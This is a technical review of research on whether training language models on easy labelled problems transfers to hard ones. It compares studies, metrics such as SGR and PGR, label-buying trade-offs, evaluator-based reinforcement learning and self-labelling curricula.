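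Yadav and colleagues included the control that the order-by-level design needs, a random sample of all five levels with as many problems as the easy set. Training on this sample gave even worse results than training on the full dataset, so the easy set's advantage did not come from its smaller size. The evidence that hard problems hurt is weaker than the evidence that they did not help. With 661 test problems at level 4 and 716 at level 5, the gap at each level is less than two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, and the largest model's overall scores were nearly equal (46.9% and 47.0%).

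Their reward may also have contributed. A correct answer earned 3 points at level 1 and 8 at level 5, while an answer the program could not read lost 6 points at any level. The share of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers that were unreadable jumped to 18% at level 5, so hard problems brought large penalties unrelated to mathematics. Every model also went through supervised fine-tuning on a fifth of the training data before reinforcement learning. The easy arm was not strictly easy-only unless that fifth also left out levels 4 and 5.

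*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) tested the same question in machine translation by varying the share of hard examples in a training set of constant size. Without any hard examples, accuracy on specialist terms was 78.7%, and a set made up entirely of hard ones raised it to 89.9%. A training set that was one-quarter hard achieved 71% of that gain. A random sample did about as well as its share of hard examples predicted.

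All of these results concern developers who can choose which problems to label, not those who cannot label the hard ones at all. Pikus and colleagues describe starting from a pool of unlabelled problems, but their method needs the answer to every problem in the pool to find the hardest tenth. A developer who has those answers has no need to save on labels. One who lacks them might instead estimate difficulty from how much the model's own answers disagree, but this might miss problems that the model consistently gets wrong.

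Their main tests also don't measure easy-to-hard generalization, because the scores combine all the test problems. The exception is a small test on the 2025 AIME, which is far harder than GSM8K. Qwen3-4B solved 5 of the 15 problems before training, 6 after training on the hardest tenth of the training data, 5 after training on either the easiest tenth or a random tenth, and 4 after training on the middle tenth.

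### Why the studies disagree

The headline conclusions of these studies are that easy data are enough, that hard data are all a model needs, and that neither transfers far. Their set-ups differ in at least four ways.

| Study | Difficulty scale | Training method | Labelled problems per arm | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kordi and colleagues | Thousands of models | Supervised | About 76 to 1,200 | Zero-shot |
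| Ding and colleagues | People or thousands of models | Supervised | One-seventh of the training set | Random sample of the same size |
| Pikus and colleagues | The model being trained | GRPO | 747 or 12 | Zero-shot and other samples |
| Yadav and colleagues | People | GRPO | About 45% of the training set | Full dataset and random sample |
| Mordig and colleagues | Number of steps | Supervised and GRPO | 20,480 (step problems) | Zero-shot and other orders |

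#### Difficulty scale

Kordi and colleagues suggest that human ratings explain why earlier studies, including the one by Hase and colleagues, found better transfer. If the sets that humans rate as easy and hard overlap in difficulty for models, moving from one to the other requires little generalization. The idea is plausible, but a partial test by Ding and colleagues counts against it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo separately on each of seven difficulty bins, once on competition mathematics with difficulty based on students' results and once on GSM8K with difficulty based on models' results. Under both scales, training helped most on test problems of similar difficulty. The test is not decisive because the datasets differ as well as the scales. A better test would sort the same problems by each scale and repeat the training.

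Bin width is a stronger candidate explanation. With ten bins, a researcher can test a jump from the first to the last, whereas a two-way split averages hard problems just above the boundary with those far beyond it. Good transfer over short distances and poor transfer over long ones would produce both sets of headline results.

#### Training method

Both studies that found narrow transfer used supervised fine-tuning, while those that found broad transfer mostly used reinforcement learning. Two papers each compared training methods on the same problems. Mordig and colleagues found that GRPO generally raised accuracy on the harder levels, while supervised fine-tuning sometimes lowered it. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler planning tasks. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved their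 results on harder tasks, and GRPO helped most.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train a vision model on only the hard images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Accuracy rose by 7.08% on ordinary ImageNet images but fell by 14.07% on ImageNet-R, which has drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. Training on images of medium difficulty gave the best balance between the two datasets.

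Part of the harm may come from the solutions rather than the problems. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on the written solutions that come with MATH, every model fell well below its zero-shot accuracy, so they had to replace those solutions with correct ones written by language models. The training method cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Hase and colleagues found strong transfer with supervised methods.

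#### Data size

A model that trains on 76 problems may fail to transfer because it has learned very little. Kordi and colleagues left two datasets with fewer than 55 problems per bin out of their main results because the models showed no clear learning on them. The smallest dataset they kept, a set of long mystery stories and similar puzzles called MuSR, has only about 76 per bin. But transfer also faded with distance on MMLU-Pro, which has about 1,200 per bin, so small bins do not explain the pattern.

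Sample size is a more serious concern for part of Pikus and colleagues' evidence. Their second task, in which a model must track objects as people swap them, has 125 training problems, so each 10% sample contains about 12. A lead based on about 12 training problems and 125 test problems could easily change with a different sample.

#### Baseline

Ding and colleagues score a model by subtracting the accuracy of one trained on a random mixture of difficulties, while Kordi and colleagues subtract zero-shot accuracy. The same model can therefore have a positive score in one study and a negative one in the other. If zero-shot accuracy is 40%, training on an easy bin gives 55% and training on a random mixture gives 60%, the easy bin scores +15 by Kordi and colleagues' method and −5 by Ding and colleagues'. Kordi and colleagues' score shows whether easy labels are better than none, which is what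 a developer who cannot get hard labels needs to know. Ding and colleagues' score shows whether easy labels are better than a mixture that includes hard ones.

The model's starting accuracy also matters, and it probably explains the sharpest conflict, between Pikus and colleagues and Yadav and colleagues. Both used GRPO on mathematics, so the training method does not explain the difference. But models with 4 to 14 billion parameters could solve the hardest tenth of a grade-school dataset at least some of the time, while a model with 1.5 billion mostly could not solve level 5 competition problems. Yadav and colleagues expect their result to reverse for much larger models. The same 500 level 5 problems could be the best training set for one model and nearly useless for another. A test of this explanation would run both sets of problems on both sizes of model and report how often each model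 solves problems at each training level before it is trained.

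## Measuring how much of the value of hard labels easy labels recover

An experiment with an untrained arm, an easy-only arm and a hard-trained arm produces three accuracies on the same hard test: $Z$, $E$ and $H$. Hase and colleagues combine them into one number, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), which is the share of the improvement from hard labels that easy labels also deliver:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{E - Z}{H - Z}$$

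SGR is 0% if easy labels are no better than no labels, and 100% if they are as good as hard ones. It is negative if easy training leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

In their slides on the paper, Hase and colleagues give an example in which a model scored 83.1% zero-shot, 89.7% with easy examples and 89.9% with hard ones. Easy labels added 6.6 points and hard labels 6.8, so SGR is 6.6/6.8, or 97%.

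### When the ratio misleads

SGR becomes unstable when hard labels add little accuracy, because it then divides one small number by another. An error of one percentage point in $E$ shifts SGR by $100/(H - Z)$ points. The shift is 2.5 points if hard labels add 40 points of accuracy, about 15 if they add 6.8, and 50 if they add 2.

Hase and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on 603 college-level science and maths questions. Each prompt included ten solved questions, from either high school or college.

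| Model size | Zero-shot | Easy examples | Hard examples | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.2% | 35.8% | 35.4% | 110% |
| 13 billion | 38.0% | 39.2% | 39.6% | 75% |
| 70 billion | 48.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 98% |

They conclude that SGR stays near 100% as models grow. The middle row is weak evidence either way. Hard examples added only 1.6 points there, so one more correct answer among the 603 would raise its SGR by 10 points.

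In a side experiment, Llama-2-70b answered StrategyQA's yes/no trivia questions, which require combining several facts, without writing out its reasoning. It scored 60.9% zero-shot, 67.5% with easy examples and 61.0% with hard ones. These scores give an extreme SGR of 6,600%, but only because the hard examples barely helped.

Similar ratios can also correspond to very different losses in accuracy. When Hase and colleagues measured StrategyQA's difficulty by the number of facts a question requires, SGR was 72% and accuracy was 2.1 points lower with easy examples than with hard ones. When they measured difficulty by how little probability smaller models gave the correct answer, SGR was 70% but accuracy was 17 points lower (66.6% against 83.6%). A developer would probably accept the first loss but not the second. A report of SGR should therefore include all three accuracies and an interval around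 the ratio.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues use a similar ratio with a different floor. Their experiments train a strong model on a weak model's labels, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - W}{C - W}$$

where $W$ is the weak supervisor's accuracy, $S$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak labels, and $C$ is its accuracy after training on correct labels.

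Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 70% zero-shot and 80% with correct labels, and training on the weak labels brings it to 68%. PGR is 8/20, or 40%. If the zero-shot score replaces the supervisor's score as the floor, the result is −2/10, or −20%. The trained model scores higher than its supervisor but lower than it did before training. This has happened on chess puzzles, where strong models trained by much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same models zero-shot.

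Hase and colleagues chose the zero-shot floor because their large models beat fully supervised smaller ones even without training. PGR shows how far a model gets beyond its supervisor, while SGR shows whether supervision improved on the model's zero-shot performance. An easy-only experiment has no weak supervisor, so PGR does not apply to it.

PGR has the same weakness as SGR when models differ in their ceilings. In the image experiment with AlexNet as the supervisor (56.6%), the smaller of two students reached 60.7% with a ceiling of 63.7%, and the larger reached 64.2% with a ceiling of 74.9%. The smaller student has the higher PGR (58% against 42%), but the larger one gained almost twice as much accuracy over the supervisor.

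Burns and colleagues' main results vary widely by task. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that reinforced the strong model's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the strong models usually recovered only about 10%. None of these figures measures easy-only training, because the weak supervisors labelled questions of every difficulty.

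### Easy and hard examples on four datasets

Hase and colleagues used four datasets: ARC (school science), a subset of MMLU (high-school and college science, maths and computing), StrategyQA, and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). They had seven measures of difficulty, though no dataset had all of them:

- school grade
- an expert's rating
- the type of thinking required, from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument
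- the length of the question
- the length of the answer
- the number of reasoning steps
- how much trouble smaller language models had with the question

They either put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt or used 160 labeled examples to train a linear probe or fine-tune a small set of added weights. They matched each easy-trained arm with a hard-trained arm that used the same number of examples, and averaged each result over five random selections of training data.

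These are the results for Llama-2-70b with examples in the prompt.

| Dataset | Easy | Hard | Accuracy with easy examples | Accuracy with hard examples | SGR, with 95% interval | Hard test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 89.7% | 89.9% | 96% ± 10 | 1,588 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 53.5% | 53.6% | 97% ± 59 | 603 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 66.2% | 68.3% | 72% ± 93 | 427 |
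| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 23.7% | 28.2% | 79% ± 60 | 333 |

Two other measures on ARC gave 98% and 100%, so the estimates all lie between 70% and 100%, the range that Hase and colleagues report. The intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling both the test questions and the training runs, are much wider than that range. The interval for MMLU runs from 38% to 156%, and the one for StrategyQA includes zero. Only the ARC results, which have the most test questions, give a precise estimate. Hase and colleagues tested whether SGR differs from zero, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is close to 100%.

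Easy labels did worst on multi-step maths, where fine-tuning on easy GSM8K problems recovered only about 50% of the gap. Easy and hard examples in the prompt worked about equally well over all GSM8K test problems (45.8% and 45.4%), but this average hides that easy examples were better on easy problems and worse on hard ones.

The GSM8K figure also depends heavily on the zero-shot baseline $Z$. Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of all test problems zero-shot and 56% with eight examples in the prompt, so most of the gain may come from learning what a solution should look like. If a better zero-shot prompt raised $Z$ on the hard problems to 20%, SGR would fall from 79% to 45% even if $E$ and $H$ stayed the same.

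#### From eighth-grade to third-grade examples

Hase and colleagues also trained on even easier examples while still testing on college questions. SGR was 74% with eighth-grade science questions and 57% with third-grade ones. They think this suggests that easy-to-hard generalization may weaken when the gap in difficulty between training and test is large. Kordi and colleagues found a much stronger version of this pattern with their ten difficulty bins.

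Accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.3%, a difference of about five questions out of 603. With Mixtral-8x7B, a model from a different developer, the share of the gap recovered fell similarly, from 80% to 64%, and accuracy differed by 1.1 points. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. Perhaps more striking, ten third-grade questions recovered more than half of the gap on college science.

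### Chess puzzles and language tasks

Burns and colleagues studied easy-only training in an appendix, using correct labels and models from the GPT-4 family. Their chess puzzles come from a website that treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle and gives both Elo ratings. A player rated 1300 should solve a puzzle rated 2000 about 2% of the time.

They fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on all puzzles and on those rated 2000 or more. Most training sets had 50,000 puzzles. The fine-tuned models beat the zero-shot baseline across all test puzzles, but on the hard ones they did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse. If hard labels help at all on the hard puzzles, SGR there is close to zero or negative.

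The models often beat the baseline on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, a few hundred points above their training data, but fell behind it on the hardest puzzles. Burns and colleagues describe the models as shifting towards easy puzzles at the expense of hard ones.

Two features of the experiment may have made transfer difficult. The models had read many games between strong players in pretraining, so the zero-shot floor was high. They also trained on hundreds of times as many examples as Hase and colleagues' models did. With the settings of the main chess experiments (five passes through the data in batches of 32), that is about 7,800 updates, compared with about 12 in Hase and colleagues' fine-tuning. Thousands of updates may replace some of the pretrained knowledge that a few updates might bring out. Neither paper tests this explanation, but measuring hard-test accuracy throughout an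 easy-only run could.

Burns and colleagues had no human difficulty ratings for the language tasks, so they used two substitutes. The first was the size of the smallest model that consistently got the question right. They trained models on questions below a difficulty cutoff, with the same number of examples at each cutoff. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder questions, but small models' accuracy began to fall once the questions were too hard for them to learn. Large models often did well after training only on easy questions. However, the test set contained questions of all difficulties, so these results don't measure accuracy on hard questions alone.

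The second substitute was a ranking that GPT-4 produced by repeatedly judging which of two questions was easier. In preliminary results, models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions transferred very well. GPT-4's ranking agreed with human difficulty levels on MATH but only weakly on some language tasks, and it tended to rate long questions as hard. Burns and colleagues note that noise in the ranking may inflate the results. If some "easy" questions are really hard, the model has received hard supervision.

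### Evidence that easy labels elicit knowledge

Ten high-school questions cannot contain the college physics that a model needs for the test. This supports Hase and colleagues' view that easy examples work by eliciting knowledge the model already has, much as one easy example set the scale in the linear example. In their slides, they describe the goal as drawing out knowledge that people suspect a model has but lack themselves.

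Examples could also help by showing the model the task format, such as answering with one of four options. To test this, Hase and colleagues wrote prompts with the right format but trivial content, such as asking which of cheese, apples, carrots and bread is usually yellow. These are the accuracies on the hard test questions.

| Model and dataset | Zero-shot | Trivial examples | Easy examples | Hard examples |
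|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b, MMLU | 48.8% | 52.7% | 54.0% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, MMLU | 48.6% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 55.9% |
| Llama-2-70b, StrategyQA | 60.9% | 65.3% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, StrategyQA | 57.8% | 63.8% | 66.9% | 65.6% |

Hase and colleagues conclude that format alone does not explain the transfer, because the best prompt was significantly better than the others in three of the four comparisons. This seems right, but the trivial examples produced between 55% and 75% of the gain that easy examples did. Much of the recovery that SGR measures can therefore come from questions clearly outside the subject.

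Trivial questions with correct answers still show the model that it should answer truthfully, so this control combines the effect of format with a little elicitation. A prompt with the same questions and random answers would separate the two effects. Canavan and colleagues include a baseline with randomly assigned labels in the prompt.

Some elicitation methods use no labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that did as well as correct labels on a task where the model was much better than people. The method scored 80%, while five human annotators averaged 60%. With this method as the floor, $H - Z$ would be about zero and SGR would be undefined, because neither easy nor hard labels gave the model anything it lacked.

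The same paper includes a task that no such method can solve, in which a poem is labelled as better if it mentions the sun. The model cannot guess this private preference without labels, because the labels define the task. Easy and hard poems would probably convey the rule equally well, so a high SGR on this kind of task would be evidence of teaching rather than elicitation.

Elicitation can also pick up a feature other than truth. Canavan and colleagues added distracting features to maths solutions, such as extra punctuation or a character in the prompt who agrees with one of the answers. They also used political statements, where political leaning is a competing feature. Methods that had worked on ordinary datasets, including the easy-only probe, did significantly worse. Training on easy examples may therefore elicit truth on clean benchmarks but a different feature on data where that feature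 stands out more.

#### Memorized answers

If a model has memorized answers to hard test questions, SGR can rise even when the easy labels are no more useful. Suppose $Z$ is 20%, $E$ is 25% and $H$ is 40%, so SGR is 25%. Now suppose the model has memorized the answers to some of the questions it gets wrong before training, and any training makes it start to use them. If this adds 20 points to both $E$ and $H$, SGR rises to 25/40, or 63%.

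Hase and colleagues may have found a case of this. On hard StrategyQA questions, Qwen-72B scored 55.7% zero-shot, 85.1% with easy examples and 84.9% with hard ones. Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7B gained only 4 to 6 points from either kind of example. Hase and colleagues suspect that Qwen had been trained on StrategyQA data with written-out reasoning. Almost any prompt in the right format might therefore have produced its SGR of 101%, so the score may not reflect perfect transfer from easy to hard questions.

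### Results on newer models

Hase and colleagues' models date from 2023, and later studies usually leave out one of the three arms. Xi and colleagues' 2026 experiments with agents include all three. For Qwen2.5-3B, the SGR was 88% in the online shop, 81% in the search engine, 118% in the crafting game, 87% in the household and 106% in the grid world, an average of 96%. Hard training added 13 to 85 points, depending on the environment, so these ratios are more stable than most of those from 2024. They also come from reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves, not from a handful of examples in a prompt.

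If an experiment has no model trained on hard problems, substituting 100% for $H$ gives a lower bound on SGR of $(E - Z)/(100 - Z)$, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The bound holds if easy training helped and hard training would have too. In Mordig and colleagues' experiment, training on problems with 1 to 5 steps raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on problems with 11 or more steps from 44% to 87%, so its SGR is at least about 77%. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 3% to 27%, which gives a bound of about 25%.

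Yadav and colleagues compared easy-only training with training on all five MATH levels, whereas SGR requires a hard-only arm. They also trained models on the even easier grade-school problems in GSM8K and tested them on the MATH problems with numerical answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% after training on GSM8K and 39.0% after training on all MATH levels. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.1% and 51.2%, respectively, but the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did worse with GSM8K (16.3% against 20.2%). They attribute the larger models' better results with GSM8K to its cleaner training signal, since all its answers are numbers.

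Results outside mathematics are less encouraging. *MetaLint* (2025) trained models to find violations of easy coding conventions, which an automatic checker can detect, and tested them on harder, hand-selected conventions. Supervised fine-tuning on the easy conventions lowered Qwen3-4B's performance and slightly raised Llama 3.2 3B's. The paper suggests that this stage led to memorization but was still needed to teach the output format. It credits a later stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, with promoting transfer to the hard conventions.

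How much of the value easy examples seem to recover can also depend on the metric. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, training on only hard examples beat training on only easy ones by 11.2 points on specialist terms. On chrF, a general measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, the easy-only model scored 66.5 and the other models scored between 67.0 and 67.4. A developer who looked only at chrF would conclude that easy examples were almost as good and would miss most of the value of the hard ones.

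### Deciding which labels to buy

Most comparisons use equal numbers of correct easy and hard labels, but hard labels usually cost more and contain more mistakes. Hase and colleagues tested the effects of both differences with linear probes on Llama-2-70b, using MMLU questions.

In the cost test, a hard label was assumed to cost twice as much as an easy one, so 20 hard labels cost as much as 40 easy ones. Models were trained on between 10 and 320 examples. At equal cost, easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not.

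In the noise test, Hase and colleagues assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. Training on easy data gave better results once about 10% of easy labels, and therefore 20% of hard labels, were wrong. Below that, hard data could still be the better choice. They cite expert accuracy of about 90% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so these error rates are realistic.

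#### Wrong answers with mostly correct steps

He, Yin and Peng (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Guiding Through Complexity*. They compared worked solutions to hard maths problems with worked solutions to easier subtasks, which GPT-4o-mini produced by splitting each hard problem into two or three parts. They varied the share of solutions with wrong final answers from 0% to 100%. Solutions to the hard problems gave better results on all five tests. Even with 90% of their final answers wrong, these solutions beat subtask solutions with 10% wrong by about 11 points on MATH.

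Wrong final answers did little harm because the steps leading to them were mostly sound. He et al. checked 60 incorrect solutions from each of several models by hand. They found errors in 11.7% of GPT-4o-mini's steps, or one or two steps in a typical 13-step solution, compared with 62.6% for an older model, Command-R-2024-03. Command-R's solutions to hard tasks were less useful than GPT-4o-mini's subtasks on four of the five tests.

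The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. A 13-step solution with one slip still contains 12 good steps, whereas a wrong label on a multiple-choice question contains no useful information. Two features of He and colleagues' design also favour the hard solutions. Their model, Llama-3-8B, had already trained on school maths and MATH levels 1 to 3, so it had less to gain from easier material. And the "weak" teacher, GPT-4o-mini, was more capable than the student, the reverse of the situation in scalable oversight. However, the subtasks came from correct solutions to the hard problems, so the arm that did worse was not strictly easy-only.

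#### A rule for buying labels

A developer who can get some hard labels could decide as follows.

1. Run a pilot with equal numbers of easy and hard labels, and measure $Z$, $E$ and $H$ on a separate hard test. The quantity that matters is the shortfall, $H - E$, in percentage points.
2. Work out how many easy labels the price of the hard ones would buy, and train on that many. If the larger easy set matches $H$, buy easy labels.
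3. Estimate both error rates by having several people label the same questions. For short answers, errors of 10% or more on easy questions and 20% or more on hard ones favour easy labels.
4. For written solutions, count wrong steps instead of wrong final answers. Hard solutions with mostly correct steps are worth buying even if many of them end in the wrong place.
5. Before choosing only one kind, try a mixture.

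Because of the second step, SGR alone is not enough to choose between easy and hard labels. If easy labels fall 0.2 points short of hard labels, as on ARC, doubling the number of easy labels can readily make up the difference. If they fall 17 points short, as on the version of StrategyQA that smaller models found hard, doubling is unlikely to be enough. The pilot also needs a large enough test set. With 600 hard questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two arms is about 3 points, treating the two scores as independent.

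The argument for mixing easy and hard examples is that adding hard ones has diminishing returns. In the translation experiment, a training set that was one-quarter hard achieved 71% of the gain from an entirely hard one. If hard examples cost twice as much as easy ones, replacing 25 of 100 easy examples with hard ones raises the cost from 100 units to 125 and adds about 8 points. Replacing the other 75 raises the cost to 200 units and adds about 3 more points.

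He and colleagues found a similar pattern. When 80% of the hard solutions had wrong answers, adding subtask solutions, 10% of which were wrong, raised average accuracy across the five tests from 33.6% to 36.0%. When 50% of the hard solutions were wrong, the same addition raised it only from 35.4% to 36.0%. Easy labels may therefore be most useful as a supplement when many of the hard labels are wrong.

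## Training on harder problems when no human labels exist for them

A developer with human labels only for easy problems can still train on hard ones by using a model to supply the training signal. The earlier table of regimes lists this as easy labels plus unlabelled hard questions. The signal can come from an evaluator trained on easy solutions or from the model's own answers. Neither source adds human labels, so the hardest labelled level does not change.

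Order also matters for a different reason here than in a curriculum. In a curriculum, the stored answer to a level 5 problem is the same whenever the model trains on it, so a bad order can only slow learning or lead to a worse solution. When the model has to label level 5 problems itself, its labels depend on what it learned at level 4, which depended on its labels there, so a bad order can produce wrong labels.

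### Scoring hard answers with an easy-trained evaluator

Judging a solution is often easier than writing one, and Sun and colleagues tested whether the ability to judge also transfers better to hard problems. They fine-tuned Llemma, a language model specialized in mathematics, on solutions to MATH problems from levels 1 to 3, and trained evaluators on the same levels. One kind of evaluator predicts whether each step is correct, another predicts whether the whole solution is correct, and a third does both. People had marked the steps as right or wrong in one of the two datasets, and an automatic procedure had estimated the marks in the other.

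An evaluator can improve answers without further training the model that writes them. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and the evaluator scores each step between 0 and 1. A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so three steps at 0.95 give 0.86, but changing one of them to 0.10 lowers the score to 0.09. In weighted voting, each final answer receives the total score of the solutions that reach it.

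In one level 5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre, and the solver must find the length of a hallway it crosses in 90 seconds. The most common answer, 36 metres, came from mixing up hours and seconds. It had 139 votes, while the correct answer, 10 metres, had 99. The evaluator's scores added up to 11.3 for 36 metres and 23.7 for 10 metres, so the weighted vote gave the correct answer.

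With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on MATH-500, compared with 46.0% for an ordinary majority vote over 256 solutions. Weighted voting had a larger advantage on harder problems, which is the study's best evidence that the ability to judge solutions transfers further than the ability to produce them.

Selecting among a model's solutions only works if at least one of them is right. Sun and colleagues also trained a 34-billion-parameter coding model on easy programming problems and had it attempt each test problem 16 times. At least one attempt was correct on 44.0% of introductory problems, 18.3% of interview-level problems and 8.0% of competition problems. Even a perfect evaluator could not have exceeded these rates by choosing among the attempts.

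### The 34.0% result, split by difficulty

The evaluator can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, which changes the model that writes the solutions. Sun and colleagues mainly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the model learns from scores on solutions it writes during training, and direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse solutions. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% on MATH-500, which the paper's abstract presents as a result of human supervision on easy problems alone.

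Most of the gain came from easy test problems. EvalScope's *math 500*, a documentation page for a model-testing tool, lists 238 problems at levels 1 to 3 and 262 at levels 4 and 5. Multiplying the percentages by these counts gives the number of problems. Every run in the table started from the easy-only fine-tuned model in its top row.

| Training | Easy test problems solved | Hard test problems solved | All |
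|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-only fine-tuning | 44.1% (105) | 14.9% (39) | 28.8% |
| PPO, easy questions with answers | 50.8% (121) | 15.3% (40) | 32.2% |
| PPO, all questions, answers to easy ones, evaluator | 53.8% (128) | 16.0% (42) | 34.0% |
| PPO, all questions with answers | 50.8% (121) | 13.4% (35) | 31.2% |
| DPO, easy questions with answers, evaluator | 53.8% (128) | 16.0% (42) | 34.0% |
| DPO, all questions, answers to easy ones, evaluator | 49.6% (118) | 10.7% (28) | 29.2% |

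The best reinforcement learning method solved 26 more problems than fine-tuning, 23 of them easy and three hard. The gain on hard problems is 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3 points if the two scores are treated as independent. The overall gain is therefore good evidence that the method improves a model on problems like those it has labels for, but almost no evidence that it helps on harder ones.

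The table gives identical scores for a DPO model that never trained on a hard question and a PPO model that trained on roughly 6,000 of them. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, and the abstract confirms only the overall 34.0%. If both rows are right, the two models did equally well on hard problems. If the DPO row is wrong, the case for adding hard questions depends on the two PPO runs without hard answers, which differ by two hard problems solved. DPO solved 14 fewer hard problems when hard questions were added.

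Hard labels did not help much either. Fine-tuning on hard problems alone solved 15.3% of the hard test problems, one problem more than easy-only fine-tuning, and PPO with answers to all the training problems solved fewer than PPO with answers to only the easy ones. A model of this size may not have been able to learn much from level 4 and 5 problems, whoever labelled them. An experiment would need a set-up in which hard labels help in order to measure how much of that benefit an evaluator recovers.

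The gain on hard problems was slightly larger on the human-annotated dataset, though the starting model was weaker. PPO with the evaluator solved 39 hard problems and 108 easy ones, compared with 32 and 67 for easy-only fine-tuning.

Neither result is strictly easy-only, because the validation set used to choose checkpoints covered all five difficulty levels. If its 500 problems follow MATH's usual proportions, about 270 of them were hard, and their answers helped choose the final model. That could matter when the gain is only three hard problems.

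### Models that label their own next level

A model can also learn to solve harder problems by answering questions slightly harder than those it has labels for, training on its own answers, and repeating the process. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, did this with small transformers on arithmetic, string copying and mazes. These tasks have a natural scale of difficulty, such as the number of digits.

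In their simplest experiment, a model trained on 2 million correct additions of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. It then repeated the following steps:

1. Generate 50,000 new addition problems, one digit longer than any so far.
2. Have the current model answer them.
3. Train on the original labelled data and all the self-labelled data, drawing half of the examples from the newest set.

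The model reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits, although the labelled problems never exceeded 16 digits. The same method extended strings from 10 characters to more than 120.

Other tasks needed a filter to remove wrong labels. With addition written in the normal order, the model got worse after a few rounds because it often left digits out. Lee and colleagues discarded any answer that was shorter than the longest in its batch by more than a set amount. Starting from labels for 10 digits, the model then stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70. The filter relies only on longer problems having longer answers, so it can be used without knowing the right answers.

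Multiplication needed smaller steps as well as a filter. Moving directly from 5-by-5-digit problems to 6-by-6 worked badly, so the researchers lengthened one of the two numbers at a time. They also trained five copies of the model from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four copies agreed on it. On 5-by-6 problems, the copies were 31% accurate on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Without any filter, accuracy on 6-by-6 problems was 13.7% after seven rounds. With both the vote and the length filter, accuracy was nearly perfect, and by round 31 the model could multiply two 9-digit numbers.

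The labelled mazes had paths of up to 9 moves. Training on the models' unfiltered answers collapsed, but keeping only answers on which three copies of the model agreed extended the models to paths of 30 moves. Filtering with a program that checked each move against the maze map worked about as well. Checking only whether the path ended in the right place was less effective.

The step size matters because a model's answers are reliable only slightly beyond its training range. This margin widened as training went on, so Lee and colleagues also tried a faster schedule that added several levels at once. The faster schedule cut the rounds needed to reach 10-by-10 multiplication from 41 to 19. However, they chose the new levels by checking where the model scored above 99% on a test with known answers, which is hard supervision. They acknowledge that a practical version would need a substitute for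 those scores.

The method also assumes that someone can produce new questions at a chosen difficulty and that the model already does slightly better than its labels. Multiplication without written intermediate steps did not meet the second condition, because the model got even the next level right too rarely to learn from its own answers.

### Labels passed through larger and larger models

Burns and colleagues applied the same idea of small steps to model size instead of problem difficulty. Small models fine-tuned on correct chess moves were poor teachers for much larger models. The share of the performance gap recovered could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but was near zero with the smallest teachers.

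They therefore put two intermediate sizes between the smallest and largest models. Each model labelled the chess puzzles for the next one up, which made three rounds of training. With direct training, accuracy levelled off as the student grew, but with this bootstrapping it kept rising, and the largest students gained the most from it.

Bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a large gap between teacher and student did not reduce the share of the performance gap recovered on those tasks. Bootstrapping helps when supervision transfers better across a small gap than a large one, and a developer can test this with a few pairs of models before building a long chain.

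Each student in the chess chain was also more capable than its teacher, so it could correct some of the teacher's errors. A model that labels the next difficulty level for itself lacks this advantage. Even more capable students can still learn their teachers' mistakes. On the chatbot task, students much larger than their teachers improved at first, then got worse before completing one pass through the training data.

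### How errors build up over ten stages

Suppose a model trains through ten stages of increasing difficulty, labelling the problems for each stage itself. It repeats every kind of mistake in its training labels, and at each stage it also gets 2% of the remaining problems wrong. The share of wrong labels after stage $k$ is then

$$e_k = 1 - 0.98^k$$

After ten stages, 18.3% of the labels are wrong, even though the model never made more than 2% new errors in any stage. These rates are assumed, but they show how much label accuracy depends on the filter.

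| Stage | No filter | Filter removes half of all wrong labels | Filter removes half of new errors, no inherited ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2.0% | 10.1% |

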